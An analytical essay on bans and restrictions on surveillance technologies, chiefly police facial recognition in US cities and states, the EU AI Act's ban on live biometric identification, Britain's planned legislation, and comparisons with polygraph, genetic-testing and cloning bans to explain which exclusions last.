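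In 2020 Vermont barred its police from using facial recognition until the legislature authorised it, so the moratorium continues if lawmakers do nothing. It is still in force, with exceptions for some drone use and, since 2021, for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Reason Foundation groups Vermont with Utah and Maryland as states that limit police facial recognition searches to specified serious offences and emergencies, and notes that Vermont also forbids using the technology to monitor protests.

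A sunset clause makes sense if lawmakers expect new evidence and want to be forced to look at it. But supporters of the restriction must then win a second vote, and opponents can let it lapse by delaying. Vermont's design puts the burden on the police, who must persuade the legislature to allow a particular use.

### The company pledges of 2020

Three large technology companies made their own promises about facial recognition within a few days in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. No law enforced them, and each company could decide what its promise meant.

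IBM announced that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. In 2023 it won a contract to build a biometric system for Britain's Home Office that includes face matching, but said this was not general-purpose software. Amazon barred police from using the face-matching feature of its Rekognition software for one year, and in 2021 extended the ban indefinitely. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed in an inventory that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, which can also detect objects such as weapons in images. Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a national law regulating it. Congress has not passed one, and in 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

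The pledges probably made little difference to the number of searches. Most police forces bought face searches from specialist companies or, as in New Orleans, got them from state and federal agencies, none of which had made a pledge.

### How many limits remain

Published counts of the surviving restrictions vary because their compilers count different things.

| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
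|---|---|---|---|
| Laperruque | End of 2024 | States that limit police use | 15 |
| The Washington Post, citing the Security Industry Association | May 2025 | Places that bar their own police from live recognition | 4 states and at least 19 cities |
| Security Industry Association | December 2025 | Places with laws specifically on facial recognition | 13 states and 23 localities |
| Reason Foundation | 2026 | States that limit or ban some police uses | 15 |

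None of these is a count of complete bans. Laperruque includes New Jersey, where the limit comes from a court ruling that defendants must be told about a search. A trade association's guide to legislation might well leave that out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation compared 17 local bans in 2022, so the number of cities with something like a ban in late 2026 is probably still around 20. Most of the bans passed from 2019 to 2021 are still on the books, but the total has stopped growing.

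States have kept passing laws on facial recognition, mostly to set conditions on its use. In seven of Laperruque's 15 states, a match cannot be the only basis for an arrest. He considers this weak, because a match can still be nearly the whole case and can taint the rest of the investigation. A 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest in Detroit goes further. Police there need other evidence before putting a matched person in a line-up, must use a different photograph from the one the software found, and may not tell the witness about the match.

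Four states require a warrant, a court order or a finding of probable cause: Maine, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah. Montana's rule covers witnesses as well as suspects and victims. Laperruque worries that after one assault at a large protest, police could use that provision to identify dozens of people who stood nearby. Utah's 2024 rule exempts schools, airports, courthouses, police buildings and critical infrastructure. It also exempts cases where police have documented reasonable suspicion that a specific person is threatening a violent felony. Laperruque thinks this last exemption could permit scanning a crowd without a warrant.

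### Obeyed warrants and broken bans

For ordinary searches, a ban that police sometimes break can restrain them more than a warrant rule they always obey. Even on a generous estimate, San Francisco's police made about 25 searches a year under their ban, compared with more than 500 at Los Angeles' rate. If the city had instead required warrants, every officer had complied, and four-fifths of those 500 searches had qualified, police would have made about 400 searches a year, 16 times as many as under the ban.

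But each of those 400 would have left an application in a court file, and under a notice rule like Montana's the defendants would have learned of the search. San Francisco's defendants had no such protection when police searches broke the ban. The documented searches may do less harm than a few secret ones if the main worry is wrongful arrest, but the ban does better, even with violations, if the worry is how often police identify people by their faces.

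A single breach of a ban on live scanning can affect everyone who walks past 200 cameras, so a ban that officers evade may protect the public less than a warrant rule that they follow. Montana uses both approaches, forbidding live scanning outright and requiring warrants for searches.

It is also uncertain whether police obey warrant rules more faithfully than bans. Montana's warrant rule dates from 2023 and Utah's from 2024, and no investigation has tested compliance with either, as reporters did with the bans in San Francisco and Austin. New Orleans gives reason for doubt. The city allowed searches under certain conditions at the time, but officers bypassed the lawful request process because it was slow. They would have less reason to evade a warrant rule if judges approved ordinary searches quickly.

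### The votes against licence-plate readers

In 2026 many American cities turned against another surveillance tool, the automatic licence-plate reader. These devices photograph passing cars and record where and when each plate appeared, so police can reconstruct a driver's movements much as Project NOLA can reconstruct a pedestrian's. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, based in Atlanta.

On 16 November San Diego's council voted unanimously to end the police department's authority to use the readers. Three members who had supported them in 2025 changed sides, two of them after learning that internal investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The department maintained that investigating misconduct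 was an authorised use. The mayor had already promised not to veto the decision.

San Diego had agreed a decade earlier to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras, but public opposition ended that programme, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history reposted by the community group PANA. The city later authorised a newer version, known as Smart Streetlights, but the council withdrew that authority by five votes to two. The same night, it renewed its approval of dozens of other police surveillance tools.

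Counts of local governments that have ended Flock contracts vary by source and period. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an ACLU figure of more than 55 in the year to July 2026. *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the watchdog group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. The causes included officers' misuse of the system, fears that immigration agents were using the data, and errors. A Los Angeles audit alleged that in two months police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

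Most of these decisions are not exclusions. A city that cancels a contract can sign another, and Smalley (2026) reports in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* that Los Angeles was still negotiating with Flock in September. San Diego withdrew a permission that its council reviews every year, so a later council could restore it as easily. Florida came closer to an exclusion in August, when its transportation department barred all plate readers, not only Flock's, from state highways. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, is a Republican, as is Greg Abbott of Texas, who stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras the same week. The facial recognition bans of 2019 and 2020 had come mostly from cities run by Democrats.

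Facial recognition itself is back on some agendas. Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, reported in August that a majority of New York's city council and the mayor's administration supported a bill to stop businesses from scanning their customers' faces. The arena's owner had used the technology to keep out lawyers who were suing the venue. A month later New Orleans refused to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing, according to Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*

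Voters and councils are clearly more willing to restrict police surveillance than they were in 2022, but they are also deciding in easier conditions. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that violent crime was at historic lows in New Orleans and much of the country. The city's ban on facial recognition, which lasted 19 months, coincided with a surge in murders.

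## The European ban on live facial recognition and its exceptions

New Orleans barred its police from using any facial recognition, then relented when murders rose. The European Union's ban is narrower, covering only live scanning by police, and from the start it had exceptions for cases such as kidnapping and terrorism. The ban is point (h) in the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It concerns police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public. The main example is live facial recognition, but the term also covers systems that recognise people by their voice or walk.

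### From a full ban to a partial one

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, with a draft that let police scan crowds to find missing people, prevent terrorism or locate suspects in major crimes. Both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to approve it, and they wanted opposite changes. In December 2022 the Council agreed on a version with new exceptions for police, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. In June 2023 Parliament voted to ban live use altogether. Biometric Update's *US state, Ireland curb police use of facial recognition* reports that Parliament's version would also have limited searches of recorded footage to serious crimes, with a judge's approval.

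France led the governments' effort to loosen the Act, according to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. After three days of talks in December 2023, Parliament gave up its full ban in return for a court approval requirement and a fixed list of crimes. This narrowed the exception for suspects. The 2021 draft covered 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, while the final list has 16 and requires at least four years. Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament, still called the final text an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

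### The three exceptions

Two days later the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which set out how it reads Article 5. The guidelines do not bind courts, but their examples show which practices the Commission would consider prohibited.

| Permitted purpose | Main limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Police must be looking for specific people | A kidnapped child whom the kidnapper is moving by car |
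| Preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack | The threat must be specific, or the planned attack genuine | A man with a knife looking for victims in a park |
| Locating or identifying a suspect or offender | The crime must be on the list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years | A wanted drug trafficker whom police expect at a festival |

Police may not scan everyone at a festival in the hope of catching anyone who is wanted. They also may not use live facial recognition to find a shoplifter or an ordinary burglar, even with a good description and a search limited to one neighbourhood and one weekend, because neither crime is on the list of offences for which the law allows it.

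Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use of live facial recognition, unlike employers using the polygraph Act's exemptions. The three exceptions therefore amount to a small licensing scheme within the ban.

### A search for a missing child

Suppose a man pulls nine-year-old Mila into a car on her way home from school. A witness sees it, and a message on the man's home computer suggests he will take her out of the city by train that evening.

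However strong the case, police can use the Act's exceptions only if their national parliament has passed a law allowing live facial recognition for that purpose. A country may adopt all three exceptions, some or none, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

Before using the system, the force must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment describes who might be affected, how the system could harm them and how staff will check its results. The force must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database, though in an emergency it may register afterwards.

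Next the police put Mila's photograph on the watch list, and they may add the man's, since kidnapping is one of the 16 crimes. They will search the central station and the next two stops on the line until midnight. The Commission would not normally accept a search covering the whole city.

The police then send a reasoned request to a judge, who must be satisfied that the scan is necessary and proportionate. A prosecutor supervising the investigation could not approve it, because the Commission does not regard that prosecutor as independent. If the case is urgent, for example because the train leaves in 20 minutes, the police may switch on the cameras first and apply within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the images, the results and any watch list they built for the search.

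When a live facial recognition system flags someone, two trained people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, unless national law treats that step as disproportionate. Officers may not arrest anyone based on the alert alone. Afterwards, the police notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes combined figures.

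The rules would differ if Mila had wandered off and nobody suspected a crime. In some countries, searching for her would be an administrative matter, so the ban wouldn't apply and the police would need only to follow data protection law. The ban also wouldn't apply to a missing-children charity that ran its own cameras, unless the police had asked it to search under their supervision.

### What the ban leaves out

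**Recorded footage.** If police film everyone entering a concert and run facial recognition software after a fight, they are not scanning in real time. The European Commission considers a delay significant enough to take a search out of the real-time category at least once the person has probably left the place. In one of its examples, police use street cameras and social media photographs to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the city. Article 5 doesn't prohibit this, though the Commission doubts that such a search would be strictly necessary under data protection law. *The AI Act isn't enough*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the distinction between live and recorded searches arbitrary because both can reveal who attended a protest.

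Searches of recorded footage are also far more established. *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* (Tracol, 2025) cites a 2021 count of 16 member states where police already ran such searches. Austria's police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects.

**Private users.** A supermarket may scan for known shoplifters without breaching Article 5, but the ban applies if the police entrust a shopping mall with the same search. Under this rule, a court would have to ask whether the police in New Orleans were directing Project NOLA's network or only receiving its alerts as tips. European shops and clubs are also subject to data protection law, which is often stricter. Regulators warned a Dutch supermarket and a French football club against using live facial recognition.

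**National security.** The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service could therefore scan faces in a public square even where the Act bars the police from doing so.

Under Recital 33 of the Act, police may identify someone who refuses or is unable to give a name during an identity check, and the Act does not require them to get prior authorisation. This is close to what American immigration agents do with Mobile Fortify. However, the Commission warns that secretly photographing a person and immediately searching a database may break the ban.

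The ban also covers only use, so a city may install cameras that can recognise faces if it leaves the function switched off. San Francisco's departments, by contrast, may not acquire such software. The ban does not apply to Ireland because it can stay out of EU rules on police cooperation, as William Fry's *Ireland's AI Act Exemptions* explains.

### National laws and the Hungarian test

Before police can use the exceptions, each government must make several choices, including which crimes to cover and who approves requests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists these choices and names no country that has finished making them. Sweden started early, and Biometric Update's *Swedish proposal tests AI Act's live public facial recognition limits* reports that a government inquiry under Kazimir Åberg concluded that the Act left room for Swedish police to use live scanning.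 Countries can also go further than the Act by forbidding all live scanning by police or extending the ban to private companies, according to EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*.

By contrast, Hungary's parliament rushed through a law in March 2025 that lets the authorities ban Pride marches and fine people up to €500 for attending a banned event. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, the law also lets the authorities use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) and other rights groups urged the Commission to take legal action. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test".

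Hungarian police would clearly break Article 5 if they scanned a march live to find people committing a petty offence. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that whether the plan broke the ban depended on whether police used live or retrospective software. Article 5 would not stop them from filming the march, searching the footage the next day and imposing the same fines, although data protection law might.

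Regulators have been able to impose penalties for breaking Article 5 since August 2025, and people affected could go to court even before that. Police forces may face small fines or none, because each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined. All the enforcement the Future of Privacy Forum describes was against private companies, under data protection law. For example, Dutch and Italian regulators imposed large fines on Clearview AI.

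### What changed in 2026

The EU reopened the AI Act less than two years after adopting it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, mainly to give companies more time and less paperwork. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the ban on live scanning, its exceptions or its safeguards. Lawmakers added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both take effect on 2 December 2026.

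The Regulation did affect the closest substitute for live facial recognition, which is searching recorded footage. The Act will require police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect to get authorisation within 48 hours, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect. This requirement is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that lawmakers postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and policing, and gives August 2030 as the date for high-risk systems meant for public authorities.

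### Britain without a ban

Britain left the EU before the Act and has no statute on police facial recognition, but its courts have set some limits. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him in public. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the scanning was proportionate, but ruled that officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on a watch list. Tracol notes that the force still uses the technology and takes this as a sign that courts are weak. But the judges objected to the lack of clear rules, which a force can fix by writing them.

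Live scanning has since spread to more police forces. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough the first time they used it (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). Eight groups opposed a planned roll-out in Nottinghamshire (Collings, 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*). London's Metropolitan Police wants fixed cameras in the city centre. Private scanning is also becoming more closely linked to policing. Facewatch, which scans shoppers for retailers, plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged person enters a shop (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*).

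The UK government now wants a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office began a ten-week consultation in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that a Police Reform Bill will contain the new rules. According to Computer Weekly, the rules are meant to set out "when use of these technologies can be justified" and to create a single regulator. Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* reported that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, was still working out the details in July 2026.

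In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026), Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, recommended that Parliament put general rules and safeguards in an Act and leave the details to secondary legislation, which is easier to update. This would regulate the technology without banning it. The campaign group Big Brother Watch wants police to use it only in the most serious cases, "like in the rest of Europe" (*Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech*, 2026).

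### Why a small error rate flags many people

Live scanning produces false alerts for the same reason that polygraph screening fails honest workers, which is that almost everyone tested is innocent. The software also compares each face with every photograph on the watch list, so a longer list makes a false match more likely.

This example uses the 56,000 faces scanned in Peterborough and three assumed rates, which are not measurements of the British system. In it, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, one in 100 people on a long watch list walks past, and the software recognises nine out of ten of those who do.

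| Photographs on the watch list | Comparisons | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a missing child) | 56,000 | 0.06 | 1 at most |
| 1,000 | 56 million | 56 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 560 million | 560 | 90 |

When police compare passers-by with 1,000 photographs, 56 of the 65 alerts are wrong, although only one passer-by in 1,000 triggers a false alert. With a single photograph, police would expect one false alert in about 18 operations of this size. The EU's requirement to search for specific people therefore protects passers-by from mistakes as well as from surveillance.

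Better software produces far fewer false alerts. If it made one false match in 100 million comparisons, the 1,000-photograph list would produce about one false alert in every two operations, compared with nine correct alerts in each operation. Even at that rate, 20 forces each running one such operation a week would scan 58 million faces a year and wrongly flag about 580 people. Police can reduce that number by requiring a closer match for an alert, but they would then miss more of the people they are looking for.

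### Whether the exceptions weaken the ban

Critics think the exceptions allow too much scanning. Tracol calls the rule a partial ban with many broad exceptions. Contributors to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog argued in December 2024 that the exceptions were vague and the safeguards insufficient. For example, a "foreseeable" terrorist attack could justify a lot of scanning in a country that treats the threat of terrorism as permanent, although the Commission insists on concrete evidence of a planned attack.

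The exceptions also probably made the ban possible, since the European Parliament voted for a full ban and could not get the governments to accept it. They already allow for the argument that undid the ban in New Orleans, that detectives need the technology to solve murders. A European police chief who makes that argument after a killing can ask the national parliament to adopt the exception for suspects, without attacking the ban. Vermont's moratorium, which also has exceptions, has outlasted the stricter bans in New Orleans and Virginia.

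The European ban is less than two years old. It is harder to repeal than a city ordinance, because the Commission would have to propose the change and both Parliament and the member governments would have to agree. The ban survived the 2026 amendments, but this is only mild evidence of its strength, because the amending law was meant to help businesses.

The greater weakness is that the ban does not cover searches of recorded footage. Police need a national law, a judge's approval and a record of the search to use an exception for live scanning, but Article 5 requires none of these for searching yesterday's footage. The cameras can also be in place before any national law allows live scanning, so a government that later wants wider powers would have little left to build.

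## What separates the exclusions that lasted from those that wore away

The European ban is too recent for us to know whether it will last, but most of the other exclusions have longer records. The table scores nine of them on legal survival, scope, compliance and causal effect.

| Exclusion | Legal survival | Scope | Compliance | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US polygraph Act, 1988 | In force | Almost unchanged | Some violations, no count | Probably large, but employers had written tests |
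| GINA, jobs and health insurance, 2008 | In force | Almost unchanged | DNA tests rare, family history questions persist | Probably small on DNA tests |
| Canada's ban on demanding genetic tests, 2017 | In force | Unchanged | Little evidence | Unclear, but insurers wanted the results |
| British and Australian cloning bans, 2001–2002 | In force, Britain's under a newer Act | Unchanged | No known breach | Probably very small |
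| San Francisco, facial recognition, 2019 | In force | Slightly narrower | At least five known breaches | Probably far fewer searches |
| California, police body cameras, 2020 | Expired after three years | Nothing left | Unknown | Unknown |
| New Orleans, facial recognition, 2020 | Repealed after 19 months | Permission with conditions | Unknown during the ban | Unknown |
| Virginia, facial recognition, 2021 | Replaced after a year | Only live tracking still forbidden | Unknown | Unknown |
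| EU, live scanning by police, 2025 | In force | Unchanged | Untested | Too early to tell |

Six of the nine exclusions are still law, and the three that ended all concerned police use of facial recognition. Whether an exclusion lasted does not track whether it was obeyed or how much it changed. Nobody is known to have broken the cloning bans, yet they probably changed very little. San Francisco's police broke the city's facial recognition ban, but they probably still made hundreds fewer searches a year because of it.

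Eight explanations could account for why some of these rules lasted and others did not. How much people lose by going without the tool explains the most, but each explanation has at least one strong counterexample.

### The tool did not work well

If this claim is true, bans on poor tools should last and bans on good ones should fall. The polygraph Act fits, since screening workers by polygraph had no scientific support. The cloning bans fit too, because cloning fails far more often than it succeeds. The bans on police use of facial recognition also seem to fit, since they fell while the software was improving.

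Canada's ban is the hardest case for the claim that a tool's accuracy determines whether its ban lasts. A test for the Huntington's gene predicts an early death very well, yet Canada forbids insurers to demand the result. The ban has survived nine years and a challenge in the country's highest court. Accuracy did affect the rules in Britain, where Huntington's is the only disease for which insurers may ask for a test result. So accuracy can decide what lawmakers exempt without determining whether the rule lasts.

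The repeal in New Orleans is also weaker support than it looks. The council had no evidence that face searches reduce violence and acted on what it hoped they would do. The searches it then allowed led to one arrest in more than two years. Something similar seems to happen in Congress. Ragusa's essay *Undoing Past Policies*, which draws on a history of congressional repeals he wrote with Nathaniel Birkhead, reports little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws to fix defects, though they often give that reason.

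### Going without it cost little

Retailers and banks opposed a full ban on polygraph tests but adapted quickly once most testing became illegal. *Honesty Testing* (1991), an article in Law & Inequality, describes written integrity tests as doing the same job for much less money and with seemingly less risk of lawsuits. It judged that they had "effectively filled the void" within three years. In 1990 OTA, the congressional office that had assessed the polygraph, estimated that 5,000 to 6,000 American businesses used written integrity tests.

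Written tests did not have to be accurate to make the polygraph ban bearable for employers. OTA reviewed studies in which employers hired everyone who took such a test and later checked who had stolen. Between 73% and 97% of those who failed had apparently stolen nothing. The test publishers replied, correctly, that much theft goes undetected, but employers had no better reason to trust these tests than they'd had to trust the polygraph.

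Most of the other lasting rules also restricted people who had little use for the technology or had found a substitute. Few employers wanted their workers' DNA, and the Affordable Care Act removed most of health insurers' motive for using it. Scientists who wanted stem cells found a way to make them without cloning. Detectives, by contrast, had no equally quick way to identify a face. Police chiefs fought the bans in New Orleans, and Virginia's legislature let its police use facial recognition again within a year.

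San Francisco is the main exception to the pattern that bans last when the tool is easy to do without. Its officers wanted face searches enough to break the law for them, yet the ban is in its eighth year. So the difficulty of going without a tool is a better predictor of whether people obey a ban than of whether the ban stays in force. California's moratorium is a lesser exception. It barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras but nowhere else, so they gave up relatively little, and it still lapsed.

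The claim can also become circular, because once a rule has lasted, it is easy to say that people must have given up little by following it. Avoiding this requires estimating the loss beforehand by looking at which substitutes are already on sale. Congress could have done that in 1988, when publishers were already selling written honesty tests.

### The rule bound everyone who wanted the tool

The polygraph Act shows most directly that an exclusion can last despite a broad exemption. It leaves every level of government free to test its own staff, and federal agencies and most police departments went on doing so, but the rule for private employers held.

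A narrower version still holds. The rule need not bind everyone who wants the tool, as long as it stops the people it does bind from getting results through somebody else. The Act does not stop police from testing a suspected thief, but it forbids the employer to ask about the result or use it, so a shop gains little from the government's exemption. GINA likewise forbids an employer to buy genetic information from somebody who already has it. San Francisco and Austin forbade their officers to ask other forces for a facial recognition match, but neighbouring forces remained free to answer, and some officers asked anyway.

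Nearby police forces that had no ban help to explain the breaches, but not which bans remained law. San Francisco and Austin both kept theirs. A workaround may even help a ban survive, because officers who can ask the next town's police to identify someone have less reason to campaign for repeal. That would also explain why neither police department made much public effort to overturn its ban, though both may have expected to lose.

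A British ban on cloning does not bind clinics overseas. This limit has mattered for three-person IVF but not for cloning, because few people want a clone enough to travel for one.

### Injured people could detect a breach and sue

A worker who has taken an illegal polygraph test knows it happened and can sue. San Francisco also lets people sue if they are affected by a breach of its surveillance law, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a survey of local surveillance laws by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. But a suspect rarely learns that an officer sent his picture to another force. The survey found only three localities that keep evidence out of court when police break the rules, the remedy a defendant would care about most.

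The comparison suggests that detection matters more than the right to sue. A law can also stay in force for decades while that right goes largely unused, as laws in Illinois and Massachusetts did. Illinois has let people sue over genetic information since 1998, but few workers did so before 2023. Nobody tried to enforce the Massachusetts lie detector notice for nearly 40 years.

Britain's agreement with life insurers is the strongest evidence against the claim. Insurers have accepted limits on asking for genetic results since 2001, although breaking the current code is not a crime. It helps that anyone can read an application form to see what it asks, and that a regulator can monitor a few dozen insurers more easily than several thousand detectives.

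### The rule was national

All five exclusions in the table that cover a whole country or more are in force, compared with one of the four that cover a city or a state. This is the clearest pattern in the record, but all four of the smaller exclusions concern facial recognition, so the table alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to the size of the territory and how much to the technology.

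The strongest evidence against the claim is that state rules on lie detectors have lasted for decades alongside the federal one. Before the federal law of 1988, 22 states restricted employers' use of lie detectors, and no wave of repeals followed. *The State of Employment Law*, a guide from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, counts 27 states that restrict such use now, although the two counts may not use the same definition.

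There is still good reason to expect local rules to be weaker. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, has studied how opponents attack laws after losing the vote on them. In a review of his book *Countermobilization*, SoRelle (2025) explains that backlash needs a motive, the means to organise and an opportunity. American government offers many opportunities, because opponents can "shop" among cities, states, courts and Congress for officials who will listen. City bans should be especially vulnerable, since a state can override them.

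No higher government overturned the two bans that ended by a vote. The New Orleans council repealed its own ordinance, and Virginia's legislature rewrote its own statute. The advantage of a national rule is that it is harder to evade. Before 1988, an employer could comply with Maryland's polygraph law and still test an applicant by assigning them to a store in Virginia. The federal Act ended that practice.

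### The rule had no end date

California's body-camera moratorium and Louisiana's cloning ban both had end dates, and both lapsed. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, explains why an end date matters. A temporary law can have the same wording as a permanent one, except that it expires if the legislature does nothing. Passing any bill takes time and effort, so whoever benefits from inaction has a large advantage. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban ended on schedule despite a bill to make it permanent.

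Supporters of end dates have made two main arguments. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that it would force Congress to debate the army again and vote in public. A more recent argument is that an end date makes a law easier to pass by helping the parties compromise, a claim that Underhill and Ayres (2022) set out to test on 1,639 American adults in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*. Kysar (2011) disputes the idea that expiry gives lawmakers better information. The cloning debate offers little support for the compromise argument, since Congress did not pass Senator Feinstein's 1998 bill even though it had a ten-year sunset clause.

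The American restriction on gene-edited babies is the strongest counterexample to the claim. Congress has renewed it every year for about a decade, which is easy because it is part of a spending bill that has to pass anyway. But supporters of California's restriction had to get a separate bill through the state senate.

Temporary laws can also become very hard to end. Eyal-Cohen (2021), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, traces a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely difficult to repeal. The difference from California's moratorium is probably that people who receive a subsidy know what they will lose when it ends, while people whose faces the police have not been scanning don't know that anything is about to change.

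Patashnik gave similar advice about social programmes in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He would put short time limits on benefits that create a strong lobby, such as dental care for pensioners, because the lobby will force a renewal. He would give programmes with scattered or weak beneficiaries at least a decade. Most exclusions also have beneficiaries like these.

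### Both parties opposed the practice

GINA passed Congress with only one vote against it. The polygraph bill won 69 votes in a Senate where Democrats held about 55 seats, so more than a dozen Republicans must have supported it. But the facial recognition bans of 2019 and 2020 came mostly from cities run by Democrats.

San Francisco is the strongest evidence against the claim that bans need support from both parties to last. Its facial recognition ban has lasted seven years in a city where one party dominates. New Orleans was a Democratic city both when it adopted its ban and when it repealed it, so a change of party cannot explain the repeal. Agreement between parties is also not enough to produce a law. Republicans and Democrats in Congress both wanted to stop people from cloning children, but neither would accept the other's bill.

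Political scientists disagree about whether support from both parties makes laws last. Ragusa and Birkhead studied 111 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and 2012. *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), Patashnik's review of their book in Washington Monthly, reports their finding that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to be repealed than one passed with the same number of votes but support from both. But *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) finds that laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by a strong, united one.

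The two findings can both be true, because Maltzman and Shipan measured how soon Congress amends a law, while Ragusa and Birkhead counted repeals. A compromise may leave both sides wanting changes but neither wanting repeal. The polygraph Act and GINA both came from a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, the kind of bargain Maltzman and Shipan expect later lawmakers to rework. Congress has hardly changed either law. Two laws are too few to refute a finding about likelihoods, but they fit the research on repeals better.

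### The practice had not yet spread

Cloning fits this claim fully, and GINA also fits because hardly any employers were using DNA tests. The polygraph Act is the main exception, because Congress closed down a trade that was large and growing. Examiners were giving more than two million tests a year by 1988, up from an estimated 300,000 in 1974.

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik compares reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields, and argues that the ones that last destroy the existing network of interests around a policy. This may help explain why the polygraph Act could last, since it did much of this at once. It made most tests illegal, which removed most of the market for them, and the publishers of written tests gained customers who did not need examiners. The city bans on facial recognition left police departments, software suppliers and neighbouring forces as strong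 as before.

When a practice is already widespread, it is more likely to affect what a law exempts than whether the law lasts. European lawmakers restricted live facial scanning, which was still rare, but did not extend the ban to searches of recorded footage, which police in 16 member states already ran. GINA did not cover life insurers, which already used medical records, and the 2026 model law for American states would let them keep using those records. The polygraph Act exempted governments, which were already testing their staff.

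A ban that comes after a practice has spread also leaves disputes over its past use to resolve. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026) reports that Milwaukee's police have stopped using facial recognition, but that cases involving their earlier searches are still in the courts.

### What research on durable laws would have predicted

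Much of this research starts from policy feedback, the idea that a law changes the politics around it. Pensions, for example, create pensioners who vote to protect them. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, advise analysts to ask in advance whether a policy will generate feedback that reinforces or undermines it. Patashnik said in his interview that one warning sign is when benefits are spread thinly and losses fall heavily on a particular group.

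That describes an exclusion almost exactly. A ban on face searches gives everyone on a street a little more privacy, while a few detectives lose a tool they use every week. The people a ban protects may not know about it, as the 2010 survey of four states found with laws against genetic discrimination. Feedback theory therefore implies that all these exclusions were fragile. That was true in New Orleans, where rising murders gave the police a reason to seek change, the mayor supported them and a simple council vote was enough to weaken the ban.

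A theory of policy feedback that counted only visible benefits would have been wrong about GINA. But Patashnik also emphasises how a law affects its opponents, and neither GINA nor the polygraph Act left many people with a strong reason to keep fighting. Feedback also helps explain why the genetic rules have not spread. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, Medicare, the American health programme for the elderly, became very popular but did not lead to cover for other groups, as some sponsors had hoped it would. GINA has likewise been secure but has not expanded into life insurance.

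Ragusa and Birkhead found that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then drops sharply. The polygraph Act and GINA are well past that point, while the facial recognition bans in New Orleans and Virginia ended within two years. San Francisco's ban will be ten years old in 2029.

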